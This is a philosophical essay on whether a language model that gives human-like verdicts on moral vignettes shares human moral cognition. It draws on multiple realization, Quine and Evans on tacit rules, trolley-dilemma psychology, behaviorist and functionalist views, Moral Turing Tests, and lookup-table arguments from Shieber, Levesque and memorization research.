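Some philosophers think that multiple realization is rarer than Putnam and Fodor assumed. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) pointed out that neuroscientists learn about the human visual system partly by studying monkeys, which would make little sense if different brains did the same job in unrelated ways. Bechtel and Mundale also suspected a mismatch in the level of detail. A philosopher who describes hunger coarsely enough to cover both people and octopuses, but describes their brains finely, will find one mental state and two brain structures. If the philosopher described hunger and brains at the same level of detail, the hunger might differ too, or the brains might be alike.

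In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued that many standard examples of multiple realization do not qualify. Shapiro had earlier illustrated the point with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them two realizations in any interesting sense. Corkscrews with different arrangements of levers are better candidates. In effect, this standard counts only differences in how a thing works, which are the differences that matter for the argument about verdicts.

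If different mechanisms rarely produce the same behavior in animals, we have some reason to expect creatures that behave alike to work alike. This reason is weaker for language models. Humans and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, but humans and language models have no common ancestor. Small networks trained on the same arithmetic task have also learned different algorithms for it. The complaint about detail also applies to inferring shared cognition from shared verdicts, since giving the same verdicts on these vignettes is a very coarse description of a mind.

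### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers and linguists had a parallel dispute about grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two systems of rules for English, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, under which exactly the same sentences are grammatical. The boys in one Danish school learn English by the first system, the boys in another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* every boy's speech, in that they describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, who know its rules and can state them.

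Native speakers mostly cannot state the rules of their grammar. Noam Chomsky held that they nevertheless unconsciously know a particular system of rules, so one grammar could be right and another wrong even if both generate the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could show which was right. Rules can fit behavior without guiding it, as the law of falling bodies fits a stone's fall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the similar example of a cyclist, who can turn a corner without knowing the complicated equations that fit the movement.

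Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine thought it useless to ask native speakers which division is the real one, because linguists who do not yet know what would make a division real do not understand the question themselves. But he allowed that speakers might be disposed to accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences from it, and not others, which would be evidence beyond their sorting of sentences into good and bad. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms adequately, though King disagrees.

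The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) used an imaginary language with ten names and ten predicates to work out what further evidence might look like. The names and predicates combine into 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One theory of this language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another has an entry for each name and predicate and a principle for combining them. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a test of whether someone understands the sentences cannot favor either one.

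*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that Evans answered by looking at how speakers acquire and lose the ability. Suppose someone learns an unfamiliar name from one or two sentences and immediately understands the other sentences that contain it, or a patient with a brain injury can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about being bald but still understands the other ninety. Either pattern would be a strange coincidence if the speaker had a separate entry for each of the 100 sentences, but would be expected if the speaker understood each word through a single internal state.

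The trolley vignettes allow a similar test. If someone who used the rule could no longer recognize consent, the two acts that use a consenting person as a means would now seem wrong. Losing the consent term in the weighted sum would change the same two verdicts. Damage to a list of eight memorized verdicts, however, could change any one of them and leave the rest alone. Seeing those two verdicts change together would therefore be evidence against the memorized list, but it would not help decide between the rule and the sum.

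Evans's language has the same difficulty. Another theory of it builds the combining principle into each of the ten predicates instead of stating it separately. Forgetting a word would have the same effects under either theory. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed looking at how speakers revise what they know. A speaker with a separate combining principle could change it once for the whole language, whereas a speaker who had it built into the predicates would have to change all ten.

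Davies also imagined a case that makes patterns of loss less conclusive. A speaker stores 100 separate sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, but the cells in each row or column share a supply of nutrients. When one supply fails, the speaker forgets every sentence containing a certain word, just as if a single entry for that word had disappeared. The failed supply is the common cause of the ten losses, but it isn't knowledge of the word. Davies thought revision would tie the cause more closely to the stored information. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts this, since someone could perhaps invent a similar story about revision.

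Evans's test is still useful because it examines which answers change together, whereas comparing identical outputs can't distinguish the procedures behind them. Budding applies it to language models by asking whether altering one internal state changes a whole group of related answers or only one. But even a positive result would show less than the term "moral cognition" suggests. Evans compared a person who believes a food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person can use the belief to warn the family or to build up resistance by taking small daily doses, while the rat can only stay away from the food. Evans thought a speaker's unconscious grammar was more like the rat's state, since speakers use it only to speak and understand language. A system could likewise have a single internal state behind all its verdicts about consent and use it for nothing else.

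### People who agree for different reasons

The same problem arises when psychologists compare people with one another. Utilitarians believe that people should produce as much well-being as possible for everyone, giving no special weight to themselves or those close to them. When someone approves of pushing one person in front of the trolley to save five, psychologists therefore often call the judgment "utilitarian". But a selfish person who feels little aversion to violence might approve as well. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that egoists reject conventional moral rules too, so rejecting the rule against killing does not show that a person cares about everyone equally.

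Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested this in four online studies of 190 to 283 Americans each. In each study, they presented dilemmas that involved killing someone at close quarters, then looked for other signs of concern for the greater good. In the first, participants who approved of more killings scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire that asked about callous attitudes, such as lack of concern for life's losers (r = .29). They were also more lenient about offenses such as padding an expense account (r = .25).

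In the second study, participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who approved of more killings would have given slightly less (r = −.12), and they did not identify more with humanity as a whole. The third study measured agreement with typical utilitarian opinions, such as the view that people in rich countries should help children in poor ones. This agreement was unrelated to how wrong participants considered the killings (r = −.03).

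Someone might care about the greater good but think that foreign aid doesn't work, so for the fourth study Kahane and colleagues wrote seven vignettes that stated which choice would do the most good. Each vignette set that choice against the interests of oneself, one's family or one's country. The correlation with verdicts on the killings was again near zero (r = −.04). Controlling for psychopathy did not reveal a relation in any of these last three studies.

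The psychopathy results are less consistent. In the third study, psychopathy was unrelated to verdicts on the killings. In the fourth, participants could donate up to a dollar of real money, and their donations were unrelated to psychopathy or any of the verdicts, perhaps because 41 percent gave nothing. So these results don't show that people who would push the man are generally callous. But the near-zero correlations make the verdict a poor guide to a person's moral outlook.

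In the fourth study, participants who scored higher on psychopathy were somewhat *more* willing to put the greater good ahead of family and country (r = .19). Kahane and colleagues suggest that these participants had weaker personal attachments to overcome. A devoted utilitarian and a person with few attachments could both choose to save a peace negotiator over their own mother. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* treats permissiveness about harming one person to help others and impartial concern for everyone as separate dimensions. It notes that people who gave a kidney to a stranger are unusually good at recognizing fear in other people's faces, while people high in psychopathy tend to be bad at it.

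Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, defended the older interpretation. They used process dissociation, which presents two versions of each dilemma with different outcomes, to estimate separately how strongly a person rejects harm whatever the outcome and how strongly the person responds to the outcome. This avoids counting a lack of aversion to harm as concern for the greater good. They also surveyed philosophers and found that self-described consequentialists, who include utilitarians, endorsed sacrificial harm more often than others did.

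The survey makes it likely that some people approve of the sacrifice on utilitarian grounds. But the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* calls it a non sequitur to conclude that laypeople who give the same verdicts as utilitarian philosophers have the same reasons. Similarly, Conway et al. (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, take process dissociation estimates to describe patterns of responses, not psychological mechanisms. Both sides can therefore accept that a single "utilitarian" verdict does not show which process produced it.

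Offenders with psychopathy may reach typical moral verdicts even though their emotions and conduct are far from typical. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people of similar age and the same sex. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgments across the dilemmas. They considered harms that required physical contact less permissible than harms that did not, although both kinds brought a greater benefit. Cima and colleagues concluded that emotional processes are not necessary for these judgments, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

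Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and other researchers have found one. When they divided psychopathic participants by how anxious they were, both groups approved of impersonal harms more often than non-psychopaths did, and the less anxious group also approved of personal harms more often. *Rational, emotional, or both?* mentions studies that linked psychopathy to choosing the utilitarian act but not to judging it morally right, which fits the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a dispute over whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society considers wrong or have different standards of their own. A study of American online workers suggests that both are true.

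Someone can also give normal verdicts without sharing the usual concerns at all. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which offenders sorted misdeeds into those that are wrong in themselves and those that merely break a convention, knowing that half belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54 percent of the variance in their answers, while overall psychopathy did not predict worse performance. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because an intelligent person can pick up the patterns in how other people use moral words. Offenders with the emotional deficits of psychopathy did worse, however, so this strategy may not work perfectly. A language model trained on human writing could also give normal verdicts by picking up these patterns.

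### Which human process?

Psychologists also disagree about how people without such deficits reach their verdicts. Most people think it is wrong to push the man in front of the trolley. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes this verdict to a quick emotional reaction against harming someone up close, which slower reasoning about harms and benefits can override. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that intuition produces nearly all moral verdicts, and that people reason mainly afterward, to justify themselves to others. In one of his examples, people keep condemning secret, harmless incest between adult siblings after they have run out of reasons.

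John Mikhail compares moral judgment with grammar as Chomsky understood it. He argues that people unconsciously analyze an act into its causes, intentions and effects, then apply rules they may be unable to state, such as one that distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. This account resembles the rule in the eight-vignette example, while Greene's competition between two responses is closer to the weighted sum. Mikhail's theory also raises Quine's question of how anyone could tell that people are following these rules and not others that would give the same verdicts.

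Experiments have not settled the matter. If Greene's dual-process theory is right, hurrying or distracting people should make them less willing to approve of a sacrifice, because it interferes with the slower reasoning. A pooled analysis of 68 published effects from 14,003 participants found an average effect in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant. However, Patil et al. (2021) used process dissociation and report findings that support the theory.

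Researchers therefore do not agree on what a language model would have to do to share people's moral cognition. Suppose a model reached its verdict on the trolley problem by weighing harms against benefits. On Greene's theory, people do the same when they approve of the sacrifice, but on Haidt's they rarely do so before they have made up their minds. The model's verdict would agree with people's to the same extent whichever theory is right.

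## The view that the right behavior is all moral judgment requires

Some philosophers would say that a language model makes moral judgments if its behavior matches human behavior fully enough, so deciding whether it does would not require knowing how people reach their verdicts.

People who hold this view have in mind a match that goes far beyond ratings. Suppose someone tells a system about a nurse who told a frightened patient that an operation had gone well when it had not. The system calls the lie wrong and explains that the patient has decisions to make. When it hears that the patient had asked not to be given bad news until morning, it hesitates and then withdraws its verdict. A week later it judges a similar case about a lawyer more leniently and mentions the nurse. Suppose also that it would respond as a thoughtful person would, whatever anyone said to it.

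### Dispositions and interpretations

The classic source for this view is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the idea that an act is intelligent because of a hidden mental event that comes before it. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, an onlooker may wonder whether it was luck or skill. Ryle's answer was to consider the soldier's further behavior, such as whether he could do it again in a stronger wind or at a different range, whether his misses creep closer to the center, and whether he can advise the man next to him.

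On this account, skill is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. Ryle thought that to call glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, not to name an inner state that causes the breaking. Mental dispositions show themselves in many more ways than brittleness does. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett compares them to a bank balance. Having a balance means that the bank is disposed to honor payments up to some amount, charge interest at some rate, hand out cash on request and so on, not that it keeps a pile of coins in a box. How the bank keeps track of all this is a question for its technicians. Ryle would presumably have treated the system's opinion of the nurse in the same way.

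The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that Ryle is commonly read as a behaviorist. But *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) cites his remark that the exercises of intelligence are "indefinitely heterogeneous" and concludes that he did not think any series of if-then statements, even an infinite one, could capture intelligence.

Michael Dummett, another Oxford philosopher, applied a similar standard to language. In a passage that Block quotes, he wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, people would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning as they have with a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. By analogy, someone could credit the system with implicit knowledge of whatever principles govern human verdicts about lying.

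In Dennett's own theory, an observer takes the *intentional stance* toward something by working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs are true. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that this strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". If attributing to the system the belief that patients deserve the truth helps an observer predict what it will say about the lawyer, and what it will do when it has bad news of its own to deliver, Dennett would say that it has that belief.

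Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) presents a less purely behavioral theory. He holds that a person believes something if they fit, closely enough, the profile of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes that lying is wrong will tend to say so and avoid lying, but will also tend to feel uneasy after telling a lie and to draw certain conclusions. If a person fits only part of the profile, there may be no simple answer to whether they have the belief. A system that condemned the nurse and then lied whenever it was convenient would be such a case. The imagined system does everything right but might still feel no unease, so Schwitzgebel can say that it fits the behavioral part of the profile and leave open whether it fits the rest.

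### Why functionalists only partly agree

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a well-known difficulty for Ryle's version. How one mental state affects what a person does depends on the person's other mental states. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice cream cone will grasp the one in front of him only if he knows what it is, and perhaps not if taking it would mean owing a favor. Likewise, someone who thinks the nurse did wrong may keep quiet to protect the nurse's job. Nobody can list what this opinion disposes a person to do without mentioning other beliefs and desires.

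Dennett can handle this because, in his theory, the observer attributes beliefs and desires together. Functionalists handle it by defining each mental state by its typical causes and effects, which include other mental states. For example, they might define the opinion that the nurse did wrong as whatever state arises from noticing a deception and combines with concern for patients to produce a complaint. Functionalists accept multiple realizability because their definitions don't depend on what a state is made of. But they require the system to have internal states that affect one another in the right way, so correct behavior alone is not enough for them.

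Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* arranges the main positions from least to most demanding. Two imaginary robots that behave exactly like a person show how the positions differ. One has a lookup table for a brain, and the other has chips that reproduce a human brain's processing neuron by neuron.

| Position | What a mind requires | Robot with a lookup table | Robot with a copied brain |
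|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorism | The right behavioral dispositions | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Input-output functionalism | A brain, natural or artificial, whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Mainstream functionalism | The right processing between input and output | Has no mind | Has a mind |
| Organicism | The biological processes of a living organism | Has no mind | Has no mind |

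Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as the dominant view and the two extremes as uncommon. He puts Block's recent work at the organicist end. The remark he quotes from Block is about sentience, though, so it need not conflict with Block's earlier view that Martians who work differently from people could be intelligent.

A robot that behaved like a person but ran very different algorithms on an artificial neural network is a more realistic case than either of these. Pelczar says mainstream functionalists should deny, or at least doubt, that it has a mind. This depends on how finely they describe the processing. A functionalist who cared only about broad roles, such as whether recognizing a deception affects the verdict, could accept different algorithms but would still need to know something about what happens inside the robot.

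Pelczar defends input-output functionalism about cognition, meaning believing, wanting, being intelligent and the like. He argues separately about consciousness. His first argument is that people ordinarily think of beliefs and desires as whatever is primarily responsible for the behavior and dispositions from which they infer them. He holds that the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs is primarily responsible, so beliefs and desires must be features of that dependence. His second argument is that natural selection favored certain brains mainly because of how they made bodies behave, and the wiring mattered mainly as a means to that. Since selection also favored those brains mainly for their cognitive traits, he concludes that those traits must be input-output traits.

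He admits that an opponent could hold that cognition lies partly in the wiring, but says nobody has given a good reason to. He answers the objection that a lookup table is too inefficient to think by pointing out that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to control their temperature, and they still control it.

The causal argument seems weaker than the reply about efficiency. Saying that a brain would give certain outputs for certain inputs nearly restates the dispositions that beliefs are supposed to explain. A mainstream functionalist can reply that beliefs explain those dispositions better if they are parts of the processing that produces them. Even if Pelczar is right, his view, like Ben-Yami's, doesn't support inferring a shared procedure from matching verdicts.

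### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the behavioral standard to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). People disagree about ethical theory, so any test that scored a machine against one theory would be controversial. They therefore considered a version of Turing's test limited to conversation about morality. If the judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion.

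They had reservations about the test themselves. Because it rewards skill in conversation, they described an alternative in which judges read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with any identifying details removed. But judges might recognize the machine because it consistently behaves *better* than people. They then suggested a comparative test, in which judges say whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they do not pick it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) point out in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* that human conduct is a low standard, and that people may reasonably want machines to make fewer moral mistakes than they do.

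A later experiment supported the worry that a machine could stand out by doing well. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning more highly, but they also identified the source more often than chance when asked. GPT-4 therefore did well by the comparative standard but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

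The comparative test also doesn't require a machine to match people. A machine can pass by answering better than they do, and to that extent its verdicts differ from theirs. It might be a useful adviser, but passing would be little evidence that it shares human moral cognition.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even the version of the test about actions uses only descriptions of them. Someone can be very good at calling helpful acts right and never help anyone. Ryle could agree, since a person who praises helping but never helps lacks much of the relevant disposition. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, still argues that passing the test is sufficient for a machine to count as acting morally, though a machine that fails might also act morally. A critic of that claim needs a case in which someone behaves rightly but something is still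 missing.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant described such a case in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so even a child can buy from him safely. He does this because a reputation for cheating would be bad for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his honesty has no moral worth because he does not act from duty.

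We might learn little about his motives from his sales. Suppose he can gain $2 by overcharging a customer, but would lose $500 in trade if anyone found out. If he cares only about money, he will cheat when 2 > 500p, where p is the chance of discovery. With a neighbor's child, p might be 1 in 10, for an expected loss of $50, so he charges the fair price. A principled shopkeeper also charges it. As long as all their customers are neighbors, the two will charge the same prices.

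A defender of the behavioral view can reply that the two shopkeepers do not match. A tourist who is leaving tonight might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering the trick. The expected loss is then 50 cents, so the first shopkeeper will cheat. Pelczar makes the same point about an atheist who plays a believer on stage. The actor says what a believer would say during the play, but is disposed to deny that God exists once it is over.

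The difference may be hard to observe. An inspector who poses as a tourist will learn nothing if the shopkeeper suspects a trap, because his suspicion raises p. Another shopkeeper might believe that God sees and punishes every theft, so that p is always 1, and he would never cheat a tourist either. The defender would have to ask what this shopkeeper would do if he lost his faith, and whether he feels guilt or only fear. These are still mostly questions about dispositions, so the defender can keep the position, but it now depends on what people would do in circumstances they may never face.

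Gerdes and Øhrstrøm report that McDermott distinguishes ethical reasoning, which applies moral principles to a case, from ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. Vignette studies do not test the second, because a language model that rates a shopkeeper's conduct has no profit of its own at stake. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes something closer to Kant's case, a simple simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

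### Does the same reply work for a lookup table?

A defender of this view can dismiss a small table, like the one of 720 ratings, by pointing to a disposition it lacks, but a complete table is harder to dismiss. In Pelczar's version, a computer controls a human body using a workbook of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible pattern of signals from the senses with a pattern to send to the muscles, and gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next. By stipulation, the body then has all the dispositions it had under its original brain, so the defender can't point to a missing one. For example, if that brain belonged to the principled shopkeeper, the body will charge the tourist fairly, and it would do so even after losing its faith.

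Ryle's work suggests two replies, but neither succeeds. The first draws on his distinction, which Tanney mentions, between habit and repetition and skill and learning. A single spreadsheet would only repeat itself, always giving the same response to the same signals. Pelczar therefore uses many spreadsheets, so that what happens on Monday can change how the body responds on Tuesday. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that this is not real flexibility, because the builders wrote everything down beforehand. Pelczar answers that he would still have a mind if a demon had written down all his brain's possible responses before his birth. The second reply is that intelligence is "indefinitely heterogeneous". That may well defeat any attempt to describe intelligence as a list of if-thens, but the body can receive only a limited number of distinguishable patterns of signals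 in a lifetime, and the table has a row for each.

The defender must therefore either require something of the internal workings, as mainstream functionalists do, and give up the claim that behavior is enough, or accept, with Pelczar, that the table thinks. The second option has the odd consequence that a table copied from Kant's principled shopkeeper would be honest on principle and one copied from his selfish shopkeeper would be honest out of self-interest, though the tables would differ only in their entries and most people will doubt that either has a motive.

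It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nobody could build a complete table, and Pelczar is more interested in neural networks that behave as people do but work differently. No published match in verdicts shows that a language model is such a network. Dillion and colleagues compared 464 of a model's ratings with people's, which is like judging a soldier's marksmanship from shots at one distance on a windless day. Ryle would want to see what the model does in other conditions, and Dennett would want to know whether the beliefs that fit its ratings also predict the rest of its behavior. By their standard, a match on verdicts alone does not establish moral judgment, and people who think the process matters can agree with them about every such study. The two sides disagree only about systems that match people in everything they would say and do, like the one that reconsidered the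 nurse's lie.

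## The view that varied behavior reveals the process

People who think that moral judgment depends on process can still use behavior as evidence of it. Procedures that give the same verdicts on one set of vignettes often give different verdicts on another, so a researcher can rule out some procedures by choosing vignettes well. On this view, the best evidence is how a system's verdict would change if the details of the case changed.

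### Changing the facts and changing the words

A researcher can edit a vignette by changing a morally relevant fact but little of the wording, or by changing much of the wording but none of the facts. Suppose three systems all judge the act permissible in the vignette "The surgeon removed Ann's kidney for her brother, and Ann had agreed." The first works out whether Ann consented. The second has memorized the vignette and gives the same verdict on anything that shares most of its words, but otherwise guesses. The third calls an act wrong whenever the description contains the word "not".

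| Vignette | Checks for consent | Compares wording | Looks for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon removed Ann's kidney for her brother, and Ann had agreed. | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| The surgeon removed Ann's kidney for her brother, and Ann had not agreed. | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| At Ann's own request, doctors took out one of her kidneys so that her brother could have it. | Permissible | Guess | Permissible |
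| The surgeon removed Ann's kidney for her brother, and Ann had agreed and was not under pressure. | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |

Adding "not" exposes the system that compares wording, but the system that looks for "not" gets the right verdict by accident. Rewording the vignette doesn't expose the system that looks for "not" either. Only the test in the last row does, and a researcher would probably write that test only after thinking of the rival system it exposes.

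A system that attended only to the moral features of two cases would ignore their labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". But people's verdicts also shift somewhat with wording, so a system that works as people do should change its verdicts where people change theirs, which is a harder test than staying constant.

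A complete lookup table would still pass all these tests, so anyone who thinks behavior reveals process needs some other way to exclude it.

### A statistical proof

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, which is all Block's argument required. He argues that a conversation can still rule the machine out with only a tiny chance of error, given a weak assumption about physics.

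An *interactive proof* is a way for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, by answering questions the prover could not have predicted. Suppose a prover claims that two huge networks of dots and lines differ in structure and are not two drawings of the same network. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles the positions of its dots and asks which network it came from. If the two have the same structure, the scrambled version fits both equally well, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds. The verifier therefore soon has no reasonable doubt about the claim, even without a proof in the ordinary sense.

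Shieber treats a Turing test in the same way. Say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A judge tries k series chosen at random and passes the system if it handles more than three quarters of them. A system without the capacity would pass with a probability of less than

e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. If the capacity requires a share a of all series and passing requires a larger share b of the sample, the bound is e^(−ck), where c = (b − a)² / 2(1 − a). Stricter standards therefore only change how many series the judge needs.

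This rules out luck, such as a monkey at a typewriter happening to produce good replies. It doesn't yet rule out the table, which really does have the capacity. For that, Shieber adds a limit on storage:

1. The system did well on a random sample, so it is almost certainly ready for at least half of the conversations that the judge might have started but didn't.
2. The number of possible conversations doubles with each additional bit of information in them, so a table that covers half of them doubles in size too.
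3. The observable universe can store at most about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, even at one bit per cube 10⁻³⁵ meters on a side. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
4. Since 2⁶⁶⁴ is about 10²⁰⁰, a table of that size runs out after some 660 bits of conversation.
5. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 660 bits is less than a minute of talk.

Both parts of the argument are necessary. A list of the replies that the judge actually heard would be short, so the storage limit alone would not rule it out. Because the judge chooses at random, the system must also be ready for everything else the judge could have chosen.

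The conclusion barely depends on the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table could still cover only about 800 words of conversation, less than five minutes of talk. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that his machine's tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. He claims only to have defeated Block's objection to the Turing test, and leaves open whether another objection might succeed.

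### Seconds of conversation

The same author later improved the estimate. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes into account that the machine has to fetch its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so entries stored too far away cannot arrive before the conversation is over. If a ball of radius r can store αr³ bits, and speech carries β bits per second, a table that fills the ball lasts for

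t = log₂(αr³) / β

seconds. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7, so each additional second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

| Where the table is stored | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole observable universe, at one bit per smallest unit of volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Only as far away as light can travel during the conversation | 27.1 seconds |
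| The same, with surface area limiting the storage | 18.1 seconds |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, at a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. The second no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

McDermott explains why a critic can't easily save the table by shrinking it with a few programming tricks. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn, even if the judge may type only 500 characters at a time, nearly all of them in common English words. To handle a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could merge these branches by storing the name in a labeled slot and inserting it where the reply requires it. The program would then keep a record of the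 judge's name, which Block's machine never did when it typed "Tom".

McDermott argues that nobody could shrink the table enough to matter without solving serious problems, such as how to represent knowledge and how people move between topics. This closes a gap in Shieber's argument, because a critic can no longer assume that a slightly cleverer table would be small enough. Training has since produced much of this compression in language models, without anyone designing the steps. That makes it less likely that they rely on a table, but their actual procedure is still unknown.

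### The Summation Room

Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses a simple example to show what the alternatives to a table look like. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for replying to messages in Chinese. Searle's replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, and he claimed that memorizing the book would not change this. Levesque replies that this depends on what is in the book.

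He asks readers to imagine someone who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty 10-digit numbers. The person looks up each total in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last gives the page with the total. This person is not adding, but Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries and could never exist. A version with only 10²⁰ entries could perhaps exist, but the chance that it would cover a random list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

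Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorized Book B would have learned to add, even if nobody told them that was what they were doing. The pamphlet would need perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, while Book A cannot be extended this way.

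He then describes other possible books. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. To add 4,758 and 3,967, someone with Book B adds 8 and 7, then 5 and 6, then 7 and 9, then 4 and 3, carrying as needed. Someone with Book D looks up 58 + 67 = 125, writes 25, carries the 1, and adds it to 47 and 39 to reach 8,725. Book C has a device that stores the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers. Levesque counts using any of the three as addition, because the person has to take the problem apart and combine the results. He says any method that does this for arbitrary lists would be addition, however bizarre it looked.

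Unlike Shieber's calculation, Levesque's example explains what must replace the table. It also shows how much remains undetermined, because Books B, C and D give identical answers by different procedures, as the two ways of multiplying do. Mistakes might tell the books apart. A misprint for 8 + 7 in Book B would cause an error whenever those digits meet in a column, while a misprint for 58 + 67 in Book D would affect far fewer sums. As in Evans's test, the answers that fail together indicate which entries they share.

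"Adding" also refers to any procedure that computes sums in this piecemeal way. If "judging morally" is similarly broad, Levesque's reasoning could support the claim that a language model makes moral judgments, but not that it makes them as people do.

### How many verdicts could a model store?

The number of possible moral vignettes grows as quickly as the number of possible sums. If vignettes vary in k features, each present or absent, there are 2ᵏ of them, which is about a million for 20 features and a trillion for 40. A table needs one bit to store each verdict of "wrong" or "permissible", so the number of bits a language model can memorize limits the size of the table.

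Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by training small models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂2,048 = 704 bits of information. As the researchers used more strings, the total amount memorized rose to a ceiling of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

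At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits. That is enough for a one-bit verdict on every combination of 37 binary features (2³⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits), but not 38 (2³⁸, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bits). The verdicts for 37 features would fill more than half of the model's capacity, leaving less for everything else it must store, such as English. Doubling the size of the model would add only one feature.

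This extrapolates from capacity experiments on models with at most 20 million parameters, and other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found 0.5 to 1. The experiment most similar to storing verdicts may be one in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels and found about 0.78. But the limit on the number of features depends on the logarithm of the storage, so any estimate from 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter gives a limit between 35 and 38 features.

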